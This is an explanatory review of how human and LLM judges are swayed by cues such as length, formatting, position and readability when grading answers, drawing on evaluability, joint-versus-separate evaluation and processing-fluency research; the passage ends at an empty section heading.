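# Cognitive heuristics shared by human and model judges when grading answers

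## How answers are graded, and what a misleading cue is

Grading an answer means judging how good it is, often without an answer key. Teachers grade essays, and paid annotators grade the output of AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a lot of grading too. People and models make some of the same mistakes. Both tend to favour answers that are long, sound confident, have neat formatting or cite authorities, even when those features have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

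Older psychology research on evaluability and processing fluency might explain this. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether something is good without comparing it with anything else, and processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand. Psychologists developed both ideas to describe people, and it is still unclear whether either applies to language models. Researchers also disagree about whether showing a judge two answers side by side makes superficial features matter more or less.

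The errors matter because developers use preference judgments to train and rank models. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that biases in such data pass easily into the finished model. Collecting more judgments averages out random error, but it does not correct a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Judges and formats

A judge is anyone or anything that grades answers. Teachers and annotators usually work from written criteria, but users who vote on public sites mostly do not. These users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the reply they prefer. The French government runs one such site, Compar:IA, and *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from it.

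Reward models and LLM judges are two kinds of program that grade answers. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer. It learns from choices between answers, and developers then use its scores to train other models. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for LLM judges: measuring how well a system performs, supplying feedback for training, and labelling data.

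A survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), sorts grading formats by how many answers the judge sees at once. In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Psychologists call the corresponding situations separate and joint evaluation. Pairwise grading takes more work because preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), ranking N answers therefore takes on the order of N² comparisons, against N separate scores in pointwise grading. For ten answers, that means 45 comparisons instead of ten scores, or 90 if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

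In practice, the formats are sometimes combined. Lambert describes datasets that start as separate ratings and are later turned into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Reward models learn from pairs but then score each answer alone. Studies that compare models with people do not always keep the format constant. On SummEval, a popular set of graded summaries, the human annotators assessed five summaries together, while Chehbouni and colleagues found later papers in which LLM judges scored one summary at a time or chose between two. When a model and a person disagree under those conditions, the difference in format may be the reason.

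### From scores to win probabilities

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the best-known voting site, turned users' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Most reward models rest on the same formula. It gives each item a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

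Suppose one answer has a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the first answer should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%, of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference counts.

To train a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the annotators' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.17 if the annotator picked the second. The calculation doesn't include the reasons for the choices, so if annotators picked long answers for their length, the scores will reflect that preference too.

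Leaderboards rescale the same scores to make them easier to read. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026) uses, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. Bradley–Terry assumes that one number per item is enough, which is only roughly true. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. The paper's explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so the weight of a detail depends partly on the answer it is compared with.

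### Cues and heuristics

A cue is an easily noticed feature of an answer, such as length or tone, that a judge may use as a sign of quality. A heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a proof is correct may instead grade it by how confident it sounds.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this idea in his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018) as attribute substitution, in which a person sets out to assess one attribute but instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily. In his example, people judge a mountain's distance by how blurred its outline looks, which works well in ordinary weather but leads them to overestimate the distance on foggy days and underestimate it on clear ones. Researchers therefore identify a heuristic by its characteristic errors, even though it may work well most of the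 time.

Kahneman also considered whether people had understood the question differently, rather than swapping it for another. He thought this unlikely for most of his cases, but it is harder to dismiss in grading. A user who votes for the better-formatted of two correct replies has made no mistake if the question was which one they prefer, but has made one if the question was which is more accurate. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluations should separate style from substance, because rating scales and preference tests both record perceptions.

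### Why a preference for long answers may not be a bias

Longer answers usually get better grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical evaluation with LLM judges, found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and had rubric scores 0.59 higher on one of the two datasets. The comparison held the question and judge constant and adjusted for which model wrote the answer. It does not establish a bias, because the longer answers may have covered more.

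Statistical adjustment has the same problem. Arena leaderboards now add terms for length, headers, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry formula to remove the effect of style from a model's score. Zilinskas and colleagues did this for the French votes. A difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 52%. They caution that longer answers may be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes quality along with bias. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability any better.

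Length and quality can be hard to separate, as a legal study shows. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three deliberately different levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to choose between them. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so they would have done much better by always choosing the longer document. Yang and colleagues then brought some of the lawyers back and regenerated the weaker document until it was longer than the excellent one. Over 300 matched judgments, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

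If the reversal changed only the sign of length's contribution, length accounts for half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points, and everything else accounts for 7.0 points of the original advantage over chance. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write a longer document may put more useful analysis in it. Yang and colleagues say their figures do not separate length bias from substance.

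In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges chose the longer of two news summaries in 74% of decided pairs. The figure dropped to 57% when every summary had to meet a fixed length budget. The budget probably removed some padding, but it may also have removed facts.

A cue effect is the change in a judgment when the cue changes and the quality stays the same, and finding one would establish a bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for a length effect with two sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a version of the other about 2.8 times as long, with nothing of substance added, so the right verdict was a tie. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, so the longer one was better. The five LLM judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the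 truncated pairs. They differed on the padded pairs, which a correlation between length and grades could not have shown. Llama 3.3 clearly favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o hardly favoured either, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one, by a margin of six verdicts in 50.

### Counting with quality held fixed

Experiments of this kind often report two numbers, which can be illustrated with ten invented pairs of answers. In each pair, answers A and B are equally good. The judge compares them as they are, then compares them again after an experimenter pads B with sentences that add nothing.

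| Pairs | Choice before padding | Choice after padding B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | B |
| 5 | A | A |
| 6 to 9 | B | B |
| 10 | B | A |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which adding the cue reverses the choice. The choice reversed in pairs 1 to 4 and pair 10, so the flip rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The denominator is worth checking whenever a paper reports a flip rate. An experimenter who counted only the five pairs that B lost without padding would find that padding reversed four of them, and could report 80% from the same data.

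The win rate at matched quality is the share of equal-quality pairs in which the answer with the cue wins. After padding, B wins 8 of 10, or 80%, while a judge unaffected by padding would give it about 50%. B won exactly half before the padding, so the cue effect is 30 percentage points. The flip rate is larger because it also counts pair 10, where the verdict moved away from B. Some flips are noise, since many LLM judges change a few verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a figure for repeat runs.

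The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If two of B's eight wins had been ties, its win rate would be 75% of decided pairs, or 70% with each tie counted as half a win. Soumik uses a signed score, which is the share of verdicts for the cued answer minus the share against it. In this example, the score would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Outside the laboratory, the hard part is knowing that two answers are equal in quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, treats answers as equal when human annotators call them tied. When annotators called a pair tied and the LLM judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This is a win rate at matched quality if the annotators ignored length. If they gave some credit for length, the shorter answer in the pairs they called tied was slightly better, and 68.7% understates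 the models' error.

Position is the one cue that takes no extra work to match answers on quality, since swapping the order of two answers cannot change which is better. Zarei and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same slot in both orders, and so preferred a different summary each time. With summaries of equal length and no tie allowed, this happened in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Offering an "Equal" option and having the judge reflect on each criterion cut total disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that judges use when they can hardly tell the answers apart.

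### What it would mean to share a heuristic

People and models could share a heuristic by erring in the same direction, under the same conditions, or through the same process. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so each finding has to be assessed separately for each of the three.

It is easiest to check whether a cue sways human and LLM judges in the same direction. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, both favoured longer responses, humans by 12.9% and LLMs by 17.3%. The two groups do not always agree. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. The people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, barely more than chance, while four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases.

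Sharing conditions is a stricter requirement, because the error must grow and shrink in the same circumstances for both judges. Suppose teachers rely on length mainly when they are tired or grading material they don't know well, while a model relies on it equally in all circumstances. Both err towards length, but a remedy such as rest would help only the teachers. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested something close to this outside grading. Mental effort changes the size of some human biases, and models told to act like people mostly failed to reproduce those changes. They came closer when the prompt explicitly mentioned cognitive biases.

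Process is the hardest, because two systems can produce similar outputs through different internal computations. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes this point to caution against reading too much into matching behaviour. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) give an example from shopping in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* When a prompt framed a purchase as a treat instead of a routine replacement, all twelve models they tested chose the expensive version more often, as people do. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because the framing makes them care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues varied price and quality to see whether the framing changed the weight the models gave to each in the same way. Both weights shifted as predicted in only 26% of combinations of model and framing.

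They conclude from this that behaviour can show that mechanisms differ, but not that they are the same. Their own evidence is weaker than this rule requires, because it compares the models with a theory and earlier studies of shoppers, not with people who answered the same questions.

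## Evaluability: why some qualities count only when options are compared

A grader can know that an answer is 300 words long without knowing whether that is enough. The psychologist Christopher Hsee argued in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) that people who judge an option alone rely on the attributes they know how to evaluate, even when other attributes matter more to them. When they can compare it with a second option, the attributes they had neglected count for more.

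An attribute is "hard to evaluate" when the judge knows its value, and knows whether more of it is better, but cannot tell how good that value is. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 but doesn't know what hotels usually cost in that country. A local would know, so the same attribute can be hard for one person to evaluate and easy for another. Yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy, because anyone who sees one value knows what the alternative is.

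### How reference information shapes a judgment

Hsee and colleagues describe each attribute by its evaluation function, a curve showing how good each value seems to people who see it alone. The curve's shape depends on what those people know about other values. Suppose two people apply to business school with entrance exam scores of 610 and 590, and a different admissions officer reviews each applicant without seeing the other.

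If the officers know only that higher scores are better, neither score means much to them and both applicants get a middling rating, so the function is flat. If the officers also know the average score, the function is close to a step, since scores above the average look good and scores below it look bad. An average of 600 would separate the two applicants, while an average of 500 would make both look about equally good. If the officers know the best and worst possible scores, the function slopes upwards and every difference affects the rating. The slope is steeper when the range is narrow, because the 20 points between the applicants are a fifth of a range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800.

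Hsee and colleagues tested this on 294 college students. Each student rated the potential of one foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), using her score on an unfamiliar exam. Some students learned nothing about other people's scores, some learned the average, and some learned the best and worst scores. The table gives Jane's mean rating.

| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
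|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without reference information, the rating rose by only 0.71 points from the lowest score to the highest, and no two ratings differed significantly. This slight rise probably came from students guessing based on other exams. When students knew the range, the rating rose by 5.26 points. When they knew the average, the rating changed little between 1,100 and 1,200 or between 1,300 and 1,400, but jumped by 1.69 points between 1,200 and 1,300, where the average lay.

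In an older survey about birds dying in uncovered oil ponds, separate groups stated how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A flat function may also explain this result, since few people know how many bird deaths would be a lot.

### How comparison reverses a preference

When one option is better on an attribute that is easy to judge and the other is better on one that is hard to judge, people's preference may depend on whether they see the options together or separately. Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a computer programmer who had to use an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The students attended the same university as the candidates and knew what the grades meant,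 but they had little idea how many KY programs made someone experienced. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding of the grades 3.7 and of the experience 2.1.

In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

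| Option | Mean price when seen with the other | Mean price when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with more experience | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with better grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with better sound, range not given | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with more discs, range not given | $204 | $256 |
| CD player with better sound, range given | $222 | $222 |
| CD player with more discs, range given | $186 | $177 |

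Students who saw only one programmer offered more pay for better grades. Those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10, and they offered the more experienced candidate slightly more. The same reversal occurred with the CD players when students did not know the range of values, but not when they did.

The range removed the reversal because it let students judge the sound of a single player without comparing it with another. A distortion of 0.003% is nine-tenths of the way from the worst value on the market to the best, while 0.01% is only two-tenths of the way. Most of the change came from the player with more discs. Its price when seen alone fell by $79 once students could tell that its sound was poor, while the price of the better-sounding player rose by only $10.

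These results count against the idea that comparison simply favours whichever attribute people consider most important, since learning the range gave them no reason to care more about sound. Hsee also produced a reversal by making one attribute easier to evaluate. He showed 98 students two televisions rated by index numbers for picture clarity and warranty, and at first told them only that higher numbers were better. Students would pay more for the television with the clearer picture, whether they saw one television or both. He then revealed that the warranty number was a length in months. Students who saw one television now tended to pay more for the longer warranty, while those who saw both still paid more for the clearer picture.

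### What the hypothesis predicts for graded answers

Hsee and colleagues connect their idea to the "Dr. Fox" studies of teaching, in which students rated slick lecturers who said little of substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. In a 1984 review of these studies, the education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness in isolation, because they have seen many lecturers, but have no clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students would give more weight to content if they compared lectures.

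Written answers pose a similar problem. A judge can recognise a confident tone in a single answer, but may not notice what the answer leaves out until another answer includes it. Pairwise grading should then make completeness count for more relative to tone. But it should also strengthen the effect of length if the judge takes length as a sign of quality, because a judge who doesn't know how long an answer should be can still see which of two is longer. The hypothesis's prediction for each cue therefore depends on how easily the judge can evaluate that cue alone, and how easily the judge can evaluate the quality that competes with it.

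Whether comparison helps also depends on what the judge can see. In the experiments, people could read the values and knew which direction was better, so comparing them was easy. But a judge who cannot find the error in either of two mathematical proofs will not find it by putting them side by side, and may fall back on tone whether grading them separately or together. Where comparison does help, a reference answer or a rubric might help a grader just as much, as the distortion range did for the students.

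### Less is better, and how well it replicates

The reversals above involve trade-offs, so neither preference is clearly wrong. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) created cases in which one option was plainly worse. He asked 104 students to price dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, making 31 intact pieces out of 40. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the small set and $23.25 for the large one. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the small set and $32.03 for the large one.

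Hsee argues that students didn't know whether 24 or 31 intact pieces was a good number for a set, but they could see whether the set was complete. The students who undervalued the large set never saw the small one, so they didn't knowingly prefer less. The same happened with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a large cup that was not full. Students who saw both offered more for the larger serving.

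Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose instead that people average the parts of an option seen alone and add them up when comparing it with another. The large dinnerware set has more intact pieces but a lower average, since only 78% of it is intact. If graders behave this way, a mildly useful extra paragraph could lower a strong answer's score in pointwise grading but raise its chance of winning in pairwise grading. Evaluability could produce the same pattern, so the dinnerware result alone doesn't show which account is right.

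Most replications have repeated a third experiment, in which people judged how generous a friend was for giving them a leaving present. People rated a friend who gave a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, as more generous than one who gave a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,646 people, using prices adjusted for inflation, and found a difference of 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.69. Each person saw only one of the presents, so the experiment confirms that people rely on an easy reference point when they judge an option by itself, but it does not test how comparing the two would change their judgments.

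Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, tested both kinds of evaluation with 403 people. People who saw only one option again rated the worse one higher, by 0.99 standard deviations for the scarf, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 for the dinnerware. People who saw both options preferred the better one less strongly than in 1998. For the dinnerware, the preference was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23, so comparison may not have produced a preference for the larger set.

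Preferences in joint evaluation were not always strong in the original work either. In 1996, the preference for the experienced programmer among students who saw both candidates had a p-value of 0.1, and the corresponding preference for the better-sounding CD player had a p-value of 0.06. These results are compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that the hard-to-evaluate attribute gain weight when options are compared. A large advantage for the small dinnerware set did shrink to almost nothing in comparison. But comparison can correct a mistaken preference without leading people to the right one, which is less encouraging than a full reversal for anyone hoping that pairwise grading will make judges choose the better answer.

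### Changing the format changes two things

Hsee and colleagues distinguish evaluation mode (whether people see options jointly or separately) from evaluation scale (the kind of response they give, such as a choice, a rating or a price). Their main experiments kept the scale constant. Students named a salary for the programmer whether they saw one candidate or two, so only the mode could have caused the reversal.

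Some other studies changed both whether people saw the options together and whether they chose or rated. In a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. Asked to choose between two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The reversal is large, but some of it could come from the change between choosing and rating.

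Changing only the response scale can reverse a preference. In a 1997 study, Nowlis and Simonson showed people several products together and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. Choosers tended to pick cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while raters favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson argue that this happens because prices are easy to compare, which suits choosing, while a brand name carries a richer meaning that people can use when rating a product. Telling people the range of microwave prices did not weaken the reversal. Hsee and colleagues do not regard this as a failed prediction, because most people already know roughly what a microwave costs.

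Switching from pointwise to pairwise grading changes both the mode (judges see two answers instead of one) and the scale (they pick a winner instead of giving a score). If length matters more in pairwise grading, either change could be the cause. An experimenter can separate them by adding a third condition, in which judges see two answers but score each one. A difference between this condition and pointwise grading would come from the mode, and a difference between it and pairwise grading would come from the scale. A fourth condition, in which judges see one answer and pick a winner, is impossible because choosing between two answers requires seeing both.

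Scores from this third condition would not be interchangeable with pointwise scores, even if both ranked the answers in the same order. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which products better than a natural reference point looked more attractive alone, and products worse than it looked more attractive side by side. A weak answer might similarly get a higher score just because the judge saw it next to another.

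Pointwise grading is also not always strictly separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum. They point out that a person who rates options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. A teacher halfway through a pile of essays, for example, has learned roughly what the class can do. An LLM judge that receives each answer in a fresh prompt has no earlier answers to recall, although its training may have given it a general idea of what answers look like. When a study has both humans and LLMs grade pointwise, the humans may therefore be closer to joint evaluation than the LLMs are.

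### Other reasons why comparison might change a judgment

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed in 1998 that people follow what they want when they see one option, and what they think they should do when they see several. In the neighbour experiment, they took equal treatment to be the "want" and the larger payment to be the "should". Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain choices between money and fairness, but they doubt that it works in general, because it is hard to say in advance whether a programmer's grades are a "want" or a "should", and because it does not explain why learning the distortion range removed the reversal for CD players.

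Justifiability is a related idea. Hsee suggested in 1996 that considerations people would struggle to defend influence them more when it is unclear what they ought to do, and that this is less clear when they see an option alone. He applied this idea to a survey in which people would pay more to improve a video recorder than to improve Denver's air when they considered each separately, but put the air first when they considered both together. Li and Hsee's *Beyond Preference Reversal* (2019) distinguishes justifiability from evaluability as explanations of how joint and single evaluations differ.

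The distinction between evaluability and justifiability matters for cues that are easy to see but hard to defend, such as an applicant's gender or an answer's layout. Suppose a teacher gives neat answers higher marks, but favors neatness less when comparing two answers. If evaluability explains this, comparing the answers made their substance easier to judge, and a good rubric should help a teacher who sees only one answer in a similar way. If justifiability explains it, the teacher relied less on neatness because they could not defend choosing an answer for its layout, and asking for written reasons might work better than a rubric.

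### When comparison exaggerates small differences

Comparison can also make people too sensitive to differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine they were selling a book of their own poems. Some students considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. They predicted 3.34 for 80 buyers, 6.26 for 160 and 8.54 for 240. Students who considered only one figure predicted 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86. Going from 80 to 240 buyers raised predicted happiness by 5.20 points when students compared the figures, but by only 0.72 points when they didn't.

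Hsee and Zhang call this overprediction distinction bias. They expect it for differences of degree but not for differences of kind, such as a gain versus a loss. Having no buyers was clearly bad even to students who saw only that case, and comparison made the gap between 0 and 80 buyers look smaller. The effect also depends on familiarity. When the outcome was a professor's letter grade for the book instead of its sales, the joint and separate results were almost identical, because students already knew how they felt about an A or a C.

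The bias can lead to bad choices. Another experiment gave Chinese students one of two tasks, writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose for others who would never learn of the alternative, and 65% of these choosers picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one of the options without choosing. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a failure rated the experience −0.71, and those who wrote about a success rated it 2.41. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

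The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. The poetry result replicated, but the other experiment, about lists of positive and negative words, did not consistently show the bias.

Distinction bias suggests that a judge who sees answers of 250 and 300 words side by side may care about a difference that the judge would miss when scoring them separately. Bakshi and colleagues' finding that votes between near-identical models were unusually decisive would fit this. But greater sensitivity is a fault only if the difference does not matter. Hsee and Zhang could call the students' predictions biased because the students were trying to predict the happiness of someone who would see only one option. A grader, by contrast, should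 notice when two otherwise identical calculations differ in one digit.

### Which mode to trust

Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how much someone will enjoy an option they will experience alone. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to choose between them. The critic reads both, but the public will read only one and might have preferred the version the critic rejected. Like the novelist's public, chatbot users usually see only one version of a reply. Voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena see two, so a model could win votes through differences that users would hardly notice.

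In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither judging options separately nor comparing them is reliable in general. People who see one option may overlook an important attribute because they cannot evaluate it, while people who see two may give an attribute too much weight because the options differ on it. Both methods are also open to manipulation. A seller whose product is weak on an attribute that is hard to evaluate alone can avoid showing it beside rival products, and a seller whose product is slightly better on a trivial attribute can encourage the comparison. Similarly, a developer who wanted a high ranking could make answers sound confident if judges score them one at a time, or slightly longer than competing answers if judges see them in pairs.

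## Processing fluency, and where its predictions differ

People tend to believe a claim more when it is easy to read or understand, so an answer in clear type and plain sentences may seem more accurate than a cramped one that makes the same points. Processing fluency, like evaluability, could explain why a judge favours a polished but weaker answer. But the two theories predict different effects when the judge sees a second answer.

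### How ease becomes a sign of truth

People who don't know whether the city of Osorno is in Chile may judge the claim by feeling, and a sentence that is easy to read can feel right. But ease has no fixed meaning, so they have to interpret it. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz proposed in 2004 that people do this using naive theories, which are informal beliefs about what their mental experiences mean. In an earlier experiment by Winkielman and Schwarz, people recalled childhood events and then learned either that pleasant memories are hard to retrieve or that unpleasant ones are. The same difficulty led them to different conclusions about how good their childhood had been.

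People probably learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes ease as a more accessible cue that people have learned to associate with truth, which they can't observe directly. True statements are more likely to be repeated, and repetition makes them easier to process. In a published *Peer Review File* on this research, one reviewer argues that ease also tends to accompany coherence, social consensus and agreement with what a person already knows. The reviewer says people go wrong because they are insensitive to the source of the ease, and so mistake a readable typeface for a sign of coherence or consensus.

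In grading, ease of reading can also be part of the quality being judged. A clear explanation is easier to follow than a muddled one and may deserve a better grade for it. Ease misleads judges when it comes from something that should not count, such as neat handwriting in a chemistry exam.

Processing fluency may explain a preference for headings and familiar phrasing, which can make an answer easier to read. It fits length and cited authorities less well, because extra length usually means more work for the reader, and citing an authority adds credibility without making the text easier to read. A preference for long answers is therefore poor evidence for fluency. It is also unclear what would correspond to felt ease in a language model. One candidate is low perplexity, which means that the model assigns the text a high probability.

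### Print contrast and repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed how easy statements were to read without changing what they said. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

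Repetition has an effect three to four times as large as that of print contrast. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements and later judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found that repeated statements scored 0.50 standard deviations above new ones in the second list, and 0.39 above their own earlier ratings.

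The effect has held up in later work. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

Comparing effects across studies is imprecise, so it helps to test repetition and print contrast in the same people. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, showed people a set of trivia statements and then a second set, in which half the statements paraphrased earlier ones. Half of the second set was printed in high contrast and half in low. Some participants rated how true each statement was, from 1 to 6, and others rated how pretty it looked. Repeating the content raised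 truth ratings by 0.43 points, while high contrast raised them by 0.10. High contrast raised prettiness ratings by a full point, and repetition had no detectable effect on them.

In a second experiment, 102 people read each statement before learning which of the two ratings they would give. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and high contrast by 0.24. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and rely mostly on the kind that suits the question. If graders do the same, layout should affect a vote for the "better" answer more than a judgment about which answer is correct.

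These results don't show that ease of seeing always has less influence than ease of understanding. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points out that showing this would require manipulations that feel equally easy, and the experiments did not match them on how easy they felt. A strong change in legibility might have a larger effect than a single repetition.

Ease of processing may explain only part of the effect of repetition. According to the referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, people believe a statement when its parts connect coherently with what they have in memory, and repetition strengthens those connections. In one of their studies, people who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" responded faster to the claim that Falstaff was his last opera, but believed it less. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both the ease of seeing a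 sentence and the ease of understanding it, and that fitting a statement into existing knowledge is itself a kind of fluency. If the referential theory is right, the repetition studies are weaker evidence of how readers respond to a tidy layout, and the smaller print-contrast effect is a better guide.

### Ease as a learned cue

If people learn that ease signals truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Christian Unkelbach tested this in 2007 with a training phase in which people judged easy-to-read statements that were false and hard-to-read ones that were true. Afterwards, they tended to judge easy-to-read statements as false. In one experiment, the training carried over to repetition, and people rated repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones.

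The reversal has limits. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) also trained people to associate high print contrast with falsehood, then varied both contrast and repetition in the test. People applied the new rule to contrast but continued to treat repetition as a sign of truth. The association was also harder to reverse when the training used repetition.

People can also learn whether to rely on ease of reading when they judge truth. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, had 88 students judge whether 56 obscure statements were true, some easy to read and some hard, with feedback after each one. For one group, the feedback always indicated that the readable statements were true and the others false, while for the other group it was unrelated to readability. In the second half of the experiment, 58.4% of the first group's judgments followed the rule that readable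 means true, compared with 46.4% of the second group's.

In another of their experiments, the feedback stopped, and the hard-to-read statements were upside down in cramped lettering instead of in the original colours. Students who had learned to trust readability still followed that rule 60.7% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the other students. They had apparently learned something about reading difficulty in general.

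In the first half of the 88-student experiment, before the feedback could have much effect, both groups were close to 50%. Readability therefore had little influence on judgments until people had evidence that it was useful. A teacher who discusses marks with colleagues may get such evidence. A chatbot user who votes for a reply usually doesn't find out whether it was correct, and so doesn't learn to trust polished writing less.

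### When people discount ease

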